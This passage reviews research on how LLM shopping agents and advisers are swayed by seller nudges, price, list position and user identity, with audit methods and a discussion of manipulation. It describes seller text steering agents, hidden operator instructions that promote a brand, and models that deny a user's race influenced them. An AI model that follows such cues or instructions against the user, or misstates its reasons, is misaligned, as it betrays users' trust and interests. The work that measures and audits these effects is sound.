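*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models as shopping agents that operated the shop's website themselves. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in the cart. The study used 50 pairs of similar products, with prices up to 50% apart and ratings up to 10 points apart on a 100-point scale.

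In some runs, the researchers added one of ten sentences below a product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!". They call these nudges, a term from behavioural economics for features that steer a choice without removing any options. They also ran versions in which the paired products had equal ratings, or equal ratings and prices. For comparison, 30 people each made 50 choices between the original pairs, with the same nudges.

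The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen, for five of the models and for people.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Nudge, equal rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
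| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | Not tested |

For people, only nudges had a statistically significant effect. Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents are more easily influenced than people on every dimension. Their figures support this for ratings and prices, where nearly all the models responded more strongly, but not for nudges. On the original pairs, the only ones people saw, nine of the 17 models responded less to nudges than people did. The largest nudge effects occurred when products had equal ratings and prices, which left the agent little else to base its choice on.

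Not every response in the table is a weakness. Most users would want an assistant to prefer a cheaper or better-rated product, although Cherep and colleagues cite research showing that customer ratings are often a poor guide to quality. Some of the nudges also contained useful information. The most effective was a recommendation from Wirecutter, a product review site, and the second most effective was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which changes what the buyer gets for the money.

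The agents seemed to follow simple rules. When ratings were equal, the effect of a lower price rose from 30 to 93 points in Llama 4 Maverick and from 15 to 83 points in o3, as if price were used only to break ties. In a separate test, small differences in price or rating were often enough to change the choice, and larger ones added little. This does not fit well with the additive score described earlier, in which doubling a price difference doubles its effect on the log-odds.

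A sentence about the user could change how the agents chose products. In tests of six models, the researchers added to the prompt that the user either distrusted expert recommendations or valued them highly. The statement of distrust nearly eliminated the effect of an expert endorsement. When the prompt said the user valued expert recommendations, the agents almost always chose the endorsed product and largely ignored price and rating.

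Some claims that sellers use to persuade people can make a model less likely to recommend a product. Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Beware*, rewrote one product description at a time in lists of ten and asked six models for recommendations. Products usually appeared more often when described as popular or discounted, and less often when described as scarce or exclusive. For coffee machines, popularity claims raised the rate of appearance by 10 to 20 points in the five models with a significant effect, while exclusivity claims lowered it by 24 to 30 points in all six. These averages include only products with a significant change, so they overstate the effect on a typical product.

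Telling the models to focus on product features did little to reduce these effects. The effects were weaker in real Amazon listings, which were much longer and often already contained sales language. The additional information probably diluted the added claim, as with the taste of the beef.

### Does more reasoning protect an agent?

Many models can reason in writing before they answer, and users or developers can often set how much they do. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasoning makes shopping agents harder to influence. They ran 3,600 agents, based on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in a simulated grocery shop. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta, for 21,600 choices in total.

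One group of agents saw a neutral page, a second saw a page with one product already selected (a default), and a third saw one product labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so agents should have picked it half the time without any influence, and they did on the neutral page.

With reasoning turned off, agents kept the default in 92% of choices and followed the satisfaction label in 96%. With high reasoning, they kept the default less often (86%) but followed the label slightly more often (98%). Some models changed much more. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 84% of the time with reasoning off but 48% with high reasoning, which is about what chance would produce. GPT-5.4-mini followed the label 91% of the time with reasoning off and 99% with high reasoning.

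Halimeh and colleagues explain the results with dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, automatic thinking from slower deliberation. In their account, a default acts on automatic thinking and a label on deliberation, so more reasoning weakens the default's effect and strengthens the label's. A simpler explanation is that only the label contains information about the product. The agents had little other information, because the shop showed only a picture and a short description of each product, so an agent that thought for longer would have had good reason to ignore the default and use the label. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the two nudges differ both in the kind of thinking they are meant to act on and in whether they contain product information.

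It also could not show whether reasoning changed the satisfaction label's influence on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model followed the label in every trial, with and without reasoning. Because a choice rate cannot exceed 100%, the label could have had a much stronger influence in one setting without changing the result.

### Measuring a cue by its price

Buecheler and colleagues raise the price of the product with the cue until the model chooses it only half the time. The extra price at that point is the cue's price-equivalent. If a model accepts a premium of up to 13% for headphones described as a best-seller, the claim's price-equivalent is 13%.

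In each test, the researchers add the cue to one product in a matched pair and raise that product's price by g per cent. Chance differences between the products, or their order on the page, could also affect the choice, so the trials are divided equally among four arrangements. The cue is on product A or product B, and the product with the cue comes first or second. This is called counterbalancing. S(g) is the average choice rate of the product with the cue across the four arrangements:

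S(g) = ¼ × (rate with cue on A, first + cue on A, second + cue on B, first + cue on B, second)

The formal definition is then:

price-equivalent = inf { g : S(g) ≤ ½ }

"Inf" (infimum) means the smallest premium at which the choice rate is 50% or lower. The researchers tested eight premiums: 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26%. They estimated where the rate crosses 50% by drawing a straight line between the results on either side. If the model chooses the product 53% of the time at a 12% premium and 33% of the time at 18%, the line crosses 50% at a premium of 12 + 6 × (53 − 50) ÷ (53 − 33) = 12.9%.

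If the choice rate never falls to one half, the result is a lower bound, such as "more than 26%". If the rate is already below one half at equal prices, the cue makes the model less likely to choose the option, and the price-equivalent is recorded as zero or less.

Each combination of product pair and premium had 24 trials, six for each arrangement. With six pairs and eight premiums, a typical test of one cue on one model took 6 × 8 × 24 = 1,152 trials. The main audit included 107 such tests, which varied in size, for a total of 113,472 trials. It covered seven models, but only GPT-4o received the full set of cues. The table shows GPT-4o's results for headphones.

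| Sentence in the description | Choice rate at equal price | Price-equivalent | Extra price on a $130 pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% | $1 |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% | $2 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% | $2 |
| A note about a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% | $3 |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% | $17 |
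| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% | $26 |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% | $28 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (other product: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% | $29 |

An audit that compared only choice rates would rate the serial number about as highly as the expert recommendation. When two products are otherwise the same, almost any difference can decide the choice, and the choice rate does not show how strong the cue was. In the logit formula, a cue that adds 4 to a product's score raises the choice rate from 50% to 98.2%, and one that adds 8 raises it to 99.97%. That difference is hard to detect in the 144 trials run for each cue at equal prices.

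Choice rates can also rank cues in the wrong order. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product described as nearly out of stock 95% of the time, compared with 72% for the one described as kept by nine out of ten buyers. But it stopped favoring the scarce product once it cost 1.6% more, whereas it favored the other until it cost 22.3% more. With the claim about buyers keeping the product, each extra percentage point of price reduced the log-odds of choosing it by only about 0.1, compared with 1.1 when neither product had a cue.

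The two tests differ slightly, because the wording about returns appeared on both products and the scarcity claim on only one. The 22.3% may therefore partly reflect a bias against the word "returns". Other rewordings of a fact had no effect on GPT-4o. It treated "25% of shoppers" the same as "1 in 4 shoppers", and a rating of 4.8 out of 5 the same as 9.6 out of 10. As with the beef, the effect depended on whether the wording drew attention to something good or something bad.

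The researchers also tested whether a cue's meaning mattered, or only the presence of an extra sentence. When the other product had a neutral sentence of similar length, the best-seller claim was still worth 10.6%. On coffee machines, a recommendation by coffee experts was worth 21.6%, but one by audio experts was worth only 1.9%, so the experts' relevance evidently affected GPT-4o's choices. Like a true best-seller claim, a relevant recommendation can be a good reason to pay more, so a high price-equivalent does not by itself show bias.

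### Why a model that ignores price cannot be ranked

In the logit model, the price-equivalent is the weight of the cue divided by the weight of price. In the worked example with headphones, the best-seller claim was worth $20. If the weight of price were a tenth as large, the same claim would be worth $200. A high price-equivalent can mean either that the cue has a strong effect on the model's choices or that price has a small effect.

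To tell these apart, Buecheler and colleagues offered each model two identical products without cues and raised the price of one. The second column of the table shows how often the models still chose the more expensive product when it cost 10% more. The other columns show price-equivalents for headphones.

| Model | Chose the dearer of two identical products | Best-seller, 10,000 customers | Expert recommendation | Few left | Returns wording |
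|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0 or less | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | Over 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% | Over 110% |

Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, chose the more expensive of two identical products almost half the time, even when it cost 80% more. It also chose the best-seller in about 70% of trials at more than double the price. Raising the price was supposed to offset the cue, but price had almost no effect on Nova Micro, so the cue's price-equivalent can't be measured for this model. The results therefore don't show that Nova Micro is the model most easily influenced by sellers. Its low price-equivalents are just as hard to interpret, because a choice rate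 that stays near 50% can cross the 50% line by chance at almost any premium.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are easier to compare, because both almost always rejected the more expensive of two identical products. The best-seller claim was worth much less to Claude, at 1.8% compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. However, the 1.8% was calculated from the averaged results of six product pairs. Measured separately, the pairs ranged from zero to more than 26%, with a median of 10%. At equal prices, Claude chose the product labeled as having few left only 19% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 95% of the time.

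The exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences between cues. For GPT-4o, rewording the question changed the price-equivalents of strong cues by up to about 8 percentage points, and with one wording the best-seller claim overtook the cue about returns. Both product categories tested were consumer electronics.

The researchers ran their tests in mid-2026, but several of the models also date from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Nova Micro and the Llama models), so the figures are weak evidence of how large these effects are in current models.

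The limit of the choice rate also applies to newer models and to models that aren't chatbots. Buecheler and colleagues ran the same tests on a September 2026 version of Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. Four cues won every trial at equal prices, but their price-equivalents for headphones ranged from 1.5% to 16.6%. Jev also differed from GPT-4o in that an expert recommendation was worth only 1.5% and the wording about returns was worth nothing.

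### Which product comes first

A choice rate of 50% can mean that a cue has no effect, but it can also come from a model that always picks the first product. In a counterbalanced test, the product with the cue comes first in half of the trials, so such a model chooses it half the time, whatever the cue says. A model that chooses at random gets the same result. To tell the two models apart, an auditor has to look at each order separately. The model that always picks the first product chooses the one with the cue in 100% of trials when it comes first and in none when it comes second, while the random model chooses it about half the time in both orders.

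Llama 3.1 8B, the seventh model in the price audit, chose the first product in about 97% of trials, so Buecheler and colleagues left it out of their comparison. GPT-4o chose the first product in 56% of all trials and in about 65% when the cue was weak. When the researchers showed models a picture of the two product cards instead of text, they chose the first product in every trial with equal prices.

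The researchers also measured the price-equivalent of first place, using identical products without cues. It was 1.0% for GPT-4o, 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, although first place almost always decided the choice when prices were equal. For these models, position mostly breaks ties. The price-equivalent was 14% for GPT-4o mini and at least 80% for Nova Micro, which again mainly reflects how little Nova Micro responds to price.

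Counterbalancing stops position from favouring one product, but position still affects the result. For GPT-4o, the scarcity claim was worth 6.1% when the scarce product came first and 0.9% when it came second. The overall figure is 1.6%, not the midpoint of 3.5%, because the researchers average the two orders' choice rates at each premium before finding where the rate crosses one half. A shop that always lists the scarce product first would probably see an effect closer to 6.1%.

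Position can also hide a real preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines experiments in which models chose between human-written and AI-written texts. Across 27 runs, the models chose the first text in 11% to 92% of trials, depending on the run. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions that it had written itself, the order decided 72% of the comparisons. It chose the AI text 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time in comparisons where it made the same choice in both orders. Audits that show two job or loan applicants side by side face the same problem.

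The effect of viewing order varies by model. In Cherep and colleagues' simulated shop, GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 points more likely to choose the product it viewed first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely to. When ratings were equal, order affected most of the 17 models, which usually favoured the product they viewed second. This may be because the agents opened the pages one after another, so they had read the second product's page more recently. In the price audit, both products appeared in a single message.

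Order matters most when a model has little other information to choose by. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how models choose between software tools from short descriptions. When the descriptions were identical, being listed first raised a tool's share of the choices by 72 percentage points in two small OpenAI models. In the smaller of the two, the effect disappeared when only one tool could do the job. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models that chose from up to 160 options favoured early ones more strongly as the list grew. They still did so when the numbers on the options were reversed, so they were responding to the order and not to low numbers. The options were not products, but a shopping agent can face a list of similar length.

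It is not clear that models are more sensitive to order than people. People showed an order effect of only 4 points in the simulated shop, which was not statistically significant. But *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports an experiment with 48 songs in which position influenced people more than it influenced most of the AI agents. A person choosing between two products can easily look at both, but few people will consider 48 songs with equal care.

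Order can affect newer models for a similar reason when they do their own searches. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on questions where one search result supported a wrong answer and another supported the right one. Swapping the two results changed the answers of nine models by 7.6 to 66 points. The tenth model's result was unclear because some responses were missing. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, only one showed a detectable effect. When the misleading result came first, Claude Opus 5 gave no wrong answers in the 58 trials where it also opened the page with the right evidence. It gave the wrong answer 43% of the time when it did not open that page.

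## When should a recommendation follow a cue?

An auditor needs a standard for judging a particular change in a recommendation, because a model would be a poor adviser if it ignored every cue and easy to exploit if it followed them all. Five standards are plausible, and they sometimes conflict.

| Standard | A change in the recommendation passes if |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The cue gives an informed adviser on the user's side a reason to answer differently |
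| Individual accuracy | What the model infers from the cue is true of this user, not only of most people in a group |
| Endorsement | The user would accept the change after learning how the cue caused it |
| Openness | The user can see, before acting on the recommendation, that the cue changed it |
| Loyalty | Nobody else gains from the change at the user's expense |

### The standards applied to one user

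If a user asking for headphones adds "I am 70 years old," the age is relevant. Hearing loss becomes more common with age, so an adviser has a reason to consider pairs that make speech clearer or have larger buttons. But relevance alone rules out few cues, because age, sex, race and income are all statistically related to a great many preferences.

Individual accuracy is a stricter standard, but an assistant usually can't check it before answering. Suppose that 60 of every 100 users aged 70 would be better off with large buttons. An assistant that always recommends large buttons serves 60 well and 40 badly, and one that ignores age does the reverse. Asking whether button size matters would serve all 100, but it would take one more message. In practice, this standard requires an assistant to ask, offer both options, or rely on more specific evidence if the user has given any.

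People differ in which changes they endorse. One 70-year-old may welcome a suggestion of large buttons, while another may find it insulting. People can also accept a change that is bad for them, especially if it comes with a persuasive explanation.

An assistant can meet the openness standard with half a sentence, such as "since you mentioned your age, I looked for large buttons", which lets the user correct a wrong guess. Answering questions afterwards is not enough, because models often deny that a user's race influenced them when it did. Openness doesn't make the advice good, however, since an assistant can openly stereotype people.

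A recommendation fails the loyalty test if someone profits from it at the user's expense. Recommending the pair with large buttons can therefore pass even if the shop earns more on it. But most stereotyping also passes, because nobody profits from it.

The standards also differ in what an auditor has to know. An auditor can often judge relevance from the prompt alone, but must know the operator's instructions and payments to judge loyalty, and needs evidence from users to judge accuracy and endorsement.

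### What a choice of words can reveal

Framing seems to fail the relevance test. "75% lean" and "25% fat" describe the same beef, so a shopper who prefers one label appears to be making a mistake. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman held that any theory of rational choice must require equivalent descriptions to lead to the same decision.

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that researchers were wrong to treat framing effects as errors just because the frames were logically equivalent. Two statements are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. A framing effect shows an error only if the frames are informationally equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which frame the speaker uses.

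Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, give a short proof that logically equivalent frames can differ in this way. A speaker chooses between frames A and B, and C is a fact that matters to the listener:

if P(says A | C) > P(says A | not C), then P(C | says A) > P(C | says B)

If speakers are more likely to use frame A when C is true than when it is false, then C is more probable after hearing A than after hearing B. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

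The choice of frame can give information about a product, as an invented example shows. A shopper doesn't know how lean ground beef usually is. Half of all packs are leaner than usual. Butchers state the lean percentage on 80% of those packs and 40% of the fattier ones, and the fat percentage on the rest. Out of 100 packs, 40 leaner and 20 fattier ones then have a "lean" label, so a pack with that label has a 67% chance of being leaner than usual. Of the 40 packs with a "fat" label, only 10, or 25%, are leaner than usual. It is therefore sensible for the shopper to prefer the "lean" label, because butchers use it more often on leaner packs.

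Experiments suggest that people do choose frames in this way. Sher and McKenzie had participants roll a die six times and report the result. Some dice had five black sides and one white side, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times, 83% of participants whose die had one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than expected. Listeners responded to the same pattern. After pouring water from a full glass into an empty one, participants were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full when asked for "a half-empty cup" than when asked for "a half-full cup".

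In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 American adults a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. One version said that girls do just as well as boys, which implies that boys set the standard, and the other reversed the order. Participants then had to say which group was naturally more skilled. Those who scored higher on a separate test of recognising such implications were more likely to pick the group that their version treated as the standard.

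So a framing effect alone does not prove that a person or a model has reasoned badly. But the argument justifies the direction of a framing effect, not its size. The inference can also be wrong. In the maths experiment, the report gave participants no reason to think either group was naturally better. Participants who cited the comparison as an influence on their judgement showed a smaller effect, so people can apparently notice an implication and reject it.

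The argument also fails when a seller chooses the frame strategically. If every butcher labels all beef "lean", a pack with that label still has a 50% chance of being leaner than usual. People do choose frames to persuade. In an unpublished experiment that Sher and McKenzie describe, participants compared a programme certain to save 200 of 600 people with a gamble on saving everyone. They were more likely to describe the options in terms of lives saved when asked to win support for the certain option. Listeners can infer from a frame what the speaker wants them to choose, but shoppers already know what a seller wants them to choose.

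People tend to give less weight to a cue when they distrust its source. *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust*, by McKenzie, Liersch and Sher, found this for both framing and defaults, which can act as implied recommendations. In four experiments on COVID vaccination, Juanchich (2023), in *How should doctors frame the risk of a vaccine's adverse side effects?*, found that positive wording about side effects made people more willing to be vaccinated if the physician seemed trustworthy. If the physician seemed untrustworthy, the wording had no effect or backfired.

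The argument does little to justify the $29 premium that GPT-4o accepted in the price audit for the more favourable wording about returns. Saying that nine in ten buyers keep the headphones might imply that a 10% return rate is low, but saying that one in ten returns them would then imply that the same rate is high, and it can't be both. GPT-4o could still infer that one seller was more confident in its product, but every seller has an interest in appearing confident, so that inference is hardly worth $29.

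### When a user discloses an identity

The case for following an identity cue is strongest when the user states it on purpose. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people asking a chatbot for social advice say that they are autistic. Users who say this usually expect it to affect the answer, and the researchers argue that ignoring it would be strange or even dismissive. The opposing argument is that the model has only the label to go on, so it replaces the person with an average or a stereotype.

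The researchers identified 12 common stereotypes about autistic people and built 120 everyday dilemmas around each, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day. Six models answered each dilemma with and without a statement that the user was autistic. The models also advised users who said they had the stereotyped trait or its opposite, such as poor or good social skills. This produced about 345,000 answers.

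Disclosure made the models more cautious. On average, they were about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave that advice in 15.5% of answers without disclosure and 74.4% with it. Most of the models also became more likely to advise against going on a date, confronting someone or trying something new.

Stereotypes explained only part of this. If a model simply assumed that an autistic user had the stereotyped trait, disclosing autism should have had its largest effects in the same dilemmas as stating the trait. But the average correlation between the two effects was low, ranging from 0.01 to 0.33 across models.

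Wohn and colleagues then interviewed 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about whether the cautious advice was good. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, while another thought the same advice made some sense. A third was glad not to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Sometimes the same person found the advice helpful in one situation and patronizing in another. The researchers conclude that "one user's bias is another user's personalization". Even so, most participants said they would tell a chatbot about their autism if they wanted advice about other people.

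Explanations also changed participants' opinions. Several who had seen only charts of the differences assumed that the models were being condescending, then became less critical after reading a model's stated reasons. An explanation may correct a misunderstanding, but it may also lead users to approve of a change that had a different cause. This is a problem for the endorsement standard if users' approval depends on the model's explanation. There were also few interviews, and each participant saw only a handful of examples that the researchers had selected.

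Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, measured the loss of individual differences directly, using survey answers instead of advice. They took 1,000 people from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and had seven models answer 55 of its questions. The models had no information about the person in one condition and received a profile in another, with details such as age, education, occupation and continent.

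The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own. They also calculated a homogenization rate:

homogenization rate = share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers are

Profiles improved accuracy in five of the seven models. GPT-5.1's accuracy rose slightly, from 0.584 to 0.613, and its homogenization rate with a profile was 80.8%. The human baseline was about 50%, which is how often another person from the same group gives answers closer to the typical ones.

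A high homogenization rate doesn't show that the models misused the profiles. Suppose three people in a group give answers of 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale. Guessing 5 for everyone is wrong by 2 points on average, while guessing the answer of another group member at random is wrong by 4. The first method is more accurate but has a higher homogenization rate, because 5 is the group's typical answer. A model that knows only someone's group makes the smallest errors on average by guessing near the middle, but its errors are largest for the people who differ most from their group.

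Homogenization fell when the models received a simulated chat about careers or investments instead of the profile, with GPT-5.1's rate dropping to 32.4%. Zhong and colleagues see this as evidence that conversation preserves individuality better than labels do. But GPT-5.1's accuracy also fell, to 0.539 with the career chats and 0.574 with the investment chats, both below the 0.584 it achieved with no information about the person. Its answers were less typical of the group but no closer to the individual's. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy rose from 0.558 with no information to about 0.60 with either kind of chat, and was 0.617 with a profile.

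A label can improve the average answer while making it worse for people who are unlike their group. Leaving the label out isn't neutral either, since GPT-4o's default neighbourhood recommendations already resembled those for White users. A reasonable compromise is to treat a disclosed identity as a starting point and let anything more specific override it. Similarly, some of the autistic participants preferred to describe relevant traits instead of giving a label, or wanted to compare the advice with and without disclosure. This takes more effort, which is a drawback for someone who came for quick help.

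### What counts as manipulation?

Philosophers agree that manipulation differs from both rational persuasion and coercion, but not on how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) covers several accounts, four of which matter most here:

- **Hidden influence.** Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. But nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, and most people would call them manipulative.
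- **Trickery.** On this account, a manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind. Noggle includes false beliefs, inappropriate emotions and too much attention to something unimportant. Nagging is a problem here too, because it need not trick anyone.
- **Pressure.** Faden, Beauchamp and King describe influence that is awkward to resist but falls short of coercion, such as a doctor's evident displeasure. This covers nagging but leaves out deception, so most philosophers treat pressure as only one form of manipulation.
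- **Carelessness.** For Klenk, a manipulator disregards whether the method of influence reveals any real reasons to the target.

Noggle's more recent proposal combines trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's own better judgement. Pressure may not always work by inducing such a choice, but the definition suits recommendations well because it focuses on what goes wrong for the person. It also avoids the question of whether a language model can itself be a victim of manipulation, because the user is a victim if a seller's text changes the model's answer and the user makes a mistake as a result.

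By this definition, a false claim that only a few items are left is manipulative, while a true and relevant claim, such as a recommendation by audio experts, normally isn't. The note about a printed serial number is less obvious because it deceives nobody, yet GPT-4o almost always chose the product with the note when prices were equal. A seller who adds such a note to exploit this is drawing attention to something unimportant, which counts as trickery in Noggle's sense.

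Sellers might reply that they have to word a return rate somehow, just as defenders of nudges argue that surgeons have to mention either the survival rate or the death rate. The encyclopedia compares this to riding a crowded train, where a passenger will inevitably bump into people, but that does not excuse deliberately shoving a rival for a job out of the door.

Secretly instructing an assistant to push one brand meets three of the four definitions. The influence is hidden, users falsely believe that the advice reflects the products' merits, and the operator disregards whether the brand suits them. An instruction to keep asking after a customer has said no would be pressure. By contrast, an instruction to recommend only products in stock does not mislead customers, because they expect a shop's assistant to do that.

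Unintended stereotyping, however unfair, is usually not manipulation. Under Klenk's definition, it might become manipulation if a developer knew about the pattern and did not care whether it served users.

Many philosophers think manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits its target, for instance because it undermines the person's ability to make their own decisions. If so, serving the user's interests is not enough to justify a recommendation.

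### Six cases

The table at the end of this section applies the five standards to six cases. In the first two, the user says the purchase is a treat and the assistant recommends the more expensive headphones, but in the second it does so because of a hidden instruction from the operator. The words and the recommendation are the same, so an audit that compares answers could not distinguish them. Only the reason differs, which is why openness and loyalty matter even when the recommendation looks sensible.

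In the third case, a parent asks for headphones for an eight-year-old, and a hidden instruction favours pairs with a volume limit. Most parents would approve of the instruction, so the only objection is that they don't know about it. Using the instruction is manipulation if hidden influence is enough, but not if manipulation requires causing someone to make a mistake.

In the fourth case, the university advice put more emphasis on part-time work when users wrote in a dialect associated with Black Americans. This advice meets only the loyalty standard. In the fifth, a model advises an autistic user to decline an invitation, and whether that advice meets the accuracy and endorsement standards depends on the user. The sixth case, the seller's strategic wording about returns, fails every standard.

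| Case | Relevance | Individual accuracy | Endorsement | Openness | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat: the model recommends the more expensive pair | Yes | Uncertain | Probably | Only if the model explains | Yes |
| Treat: a hidden instruction promotes the same pair | Yes | Uncertain | No | No | No |
| Child: a hidden instruction favours a volume limit | Yes | Probably | Probably | No | Yes |
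| Dialect: the advice emphasizes part-time work | No | Doubtful | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Autism: the advice is to decline an invitation | Yes | Varies by user | Varies by user | Only if the model explains | Yes |
| Returns: the model accepts a $29 premium for a reworded fact | No | No | No | No | No |

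## Why can a cue mislead a bias audit about its cause?

An auditor who changes one phrase in a prompt also changes everything the model infers from that phrase. For example, someone who calls a pair of headphones a treat probably has money to spare and cares about sound. A paired audit does not show which of these inferences changed the recommendation, and whether the change counts as bias may depend on that. Recommending better headphones because the user seemed to care about sound is much easier to defend than recommending them because the model inferred the user's income from a name.

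### Splitting a gap into its parts

Suppose an audit compares two names, and the model infers a budget from each. The simplest way to split the result is:

observed gap = direct effect of the cue + effect of the inferred trait × difference in that trait

In an invented example, the model recommends premium headphones to 50% of users with name A and 42% of users with name B, a gap of 8 percentage points. The model infers a budget of $150 for the first group and $120 for the second, and each extra dollar raises the rate of premium recommendations by 0.2 points. The $30 difference in inferred budget therefore accounts for 0.2 × 30 = 6 of the 8 points. The auditor can check this by stating the same budget in both prompts.

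| Budget in the prompt | Name A | Name B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated (the model assumes $150 for A and $120 for B) | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| $150 for both | 50% | 48% | 2 points |
| $120 for both | 44% | 42% | 2 points |

The remaining 2 points are the direct effect, which is "direct" only in the sense that it does not depend on the budget. It still includes the effects of anything else the model may have inferred, such as the user's taste or age. Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect because the experimenter fixes the trait, here the budget. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) showed in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* how to estimate it in surveys by giving some respondents information about the trait and withholding it from others.

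The formula assumes that an extra dollar has the same effect for both names and at every budget, which may not be true of real models. If both prompts stated a budget of $500, for example, the model might recommend the premium pair for both names. The gap would then disappear, even though the name still mattered at ordinary budgets. Auditors should therefore test several budgets.

An inferred trait contributes to the gap only if the model infers different values for the two users and also uses them. There is some evidence for each condition separately. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when asked for a person's social class, answered "lower class" for 12% of Black people and 4% of White people. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) reports that a student's stated income affected the teaching material in every model tested.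 For example, GPT-4o mini's explanations for high-income Indian students were 0.43 school grades harder than those for low-income ones. Race and gender mostly had no significant effect in that study, so any income the models inferred from them apparently did not change the material.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured both conditions in the same eight models. It used ten Chilean surnames associated with the elite, ten common ones, and ten rare ones with no particular status. The models first divided 100 probability points among possible universities and schools for a person with each surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave high-status options 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones, and Llama 4 Maverick gave them 7 more. The models then scored 192 fictional applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with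 only the names changed.

The surnames' status hardly affected these scores. In five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the difference between elite and common surnames was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The results for the other three were borderline or too imprecise to tell. However, each application contained four kinds of relevant evidence, whereas a request for headphones may contain none, which leaves more room for a guess about the user to affect the answer.

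### Is the budget a confound or a mediator?

A confound changes along with the tested feature and could itself produce the difference in recommendations. If the prompts with name B also contained a spelling mistake, that would be a confound, and the auditor should remove it. The budget that the model infers from the name is a mediator, which means it is one of the steps by which the name changes the recommendation.

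Controlling for a mediator changes what the audit measures. Stating a budget in both prompts reduces the gap to 2 points, but customers with name B who don't mention a budget will still see the premium pair 8 points less often. Assuming from their name that they have less money may be what is unfair to them, and an audit that reported only the 2-point gap would hide this.

The 8 points are the total effect, which measures how differently the assistant treats two people who write the same request. A discrimination audit should usually measure this effect. The 2 points measure how differently the assistant would treat them if both stated the same budget. That figure helps a company that wants to fix the problem, because it suggests that asking customers about their budget would remove most of the gap. It also helps an auditor who suspects a planted preference, since an inferred budget is a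 more innocent explanation for the other 6 points.

The calculation can't show whether those 6 points are unfair. The numbers could be the same if the cue were the treat sentence instead of a name, but then inferring a higher budget would be a reasonable response to what the user said.

Whether a trait is a confound can also depend on the claim. If an auditor wants to know how a model treats Black users but chooses names common in poorer Black families, social class is a confound, because other names might have given a different result. But if the model treats Black users as poor whatever their names, class mediates the effect of race on the recommendation. Bertrand and Mullainathan's check, which compared names from more and less educated families within each racial group, addresses only the confound.

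### Information equivalence

Survey researchers face the same problem with people. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, extended Sher and McKenzie's condition for equivalent frames to experiments that describe an imaginary situation in two versions:

B(version 1) = B(version 0), for every respondent

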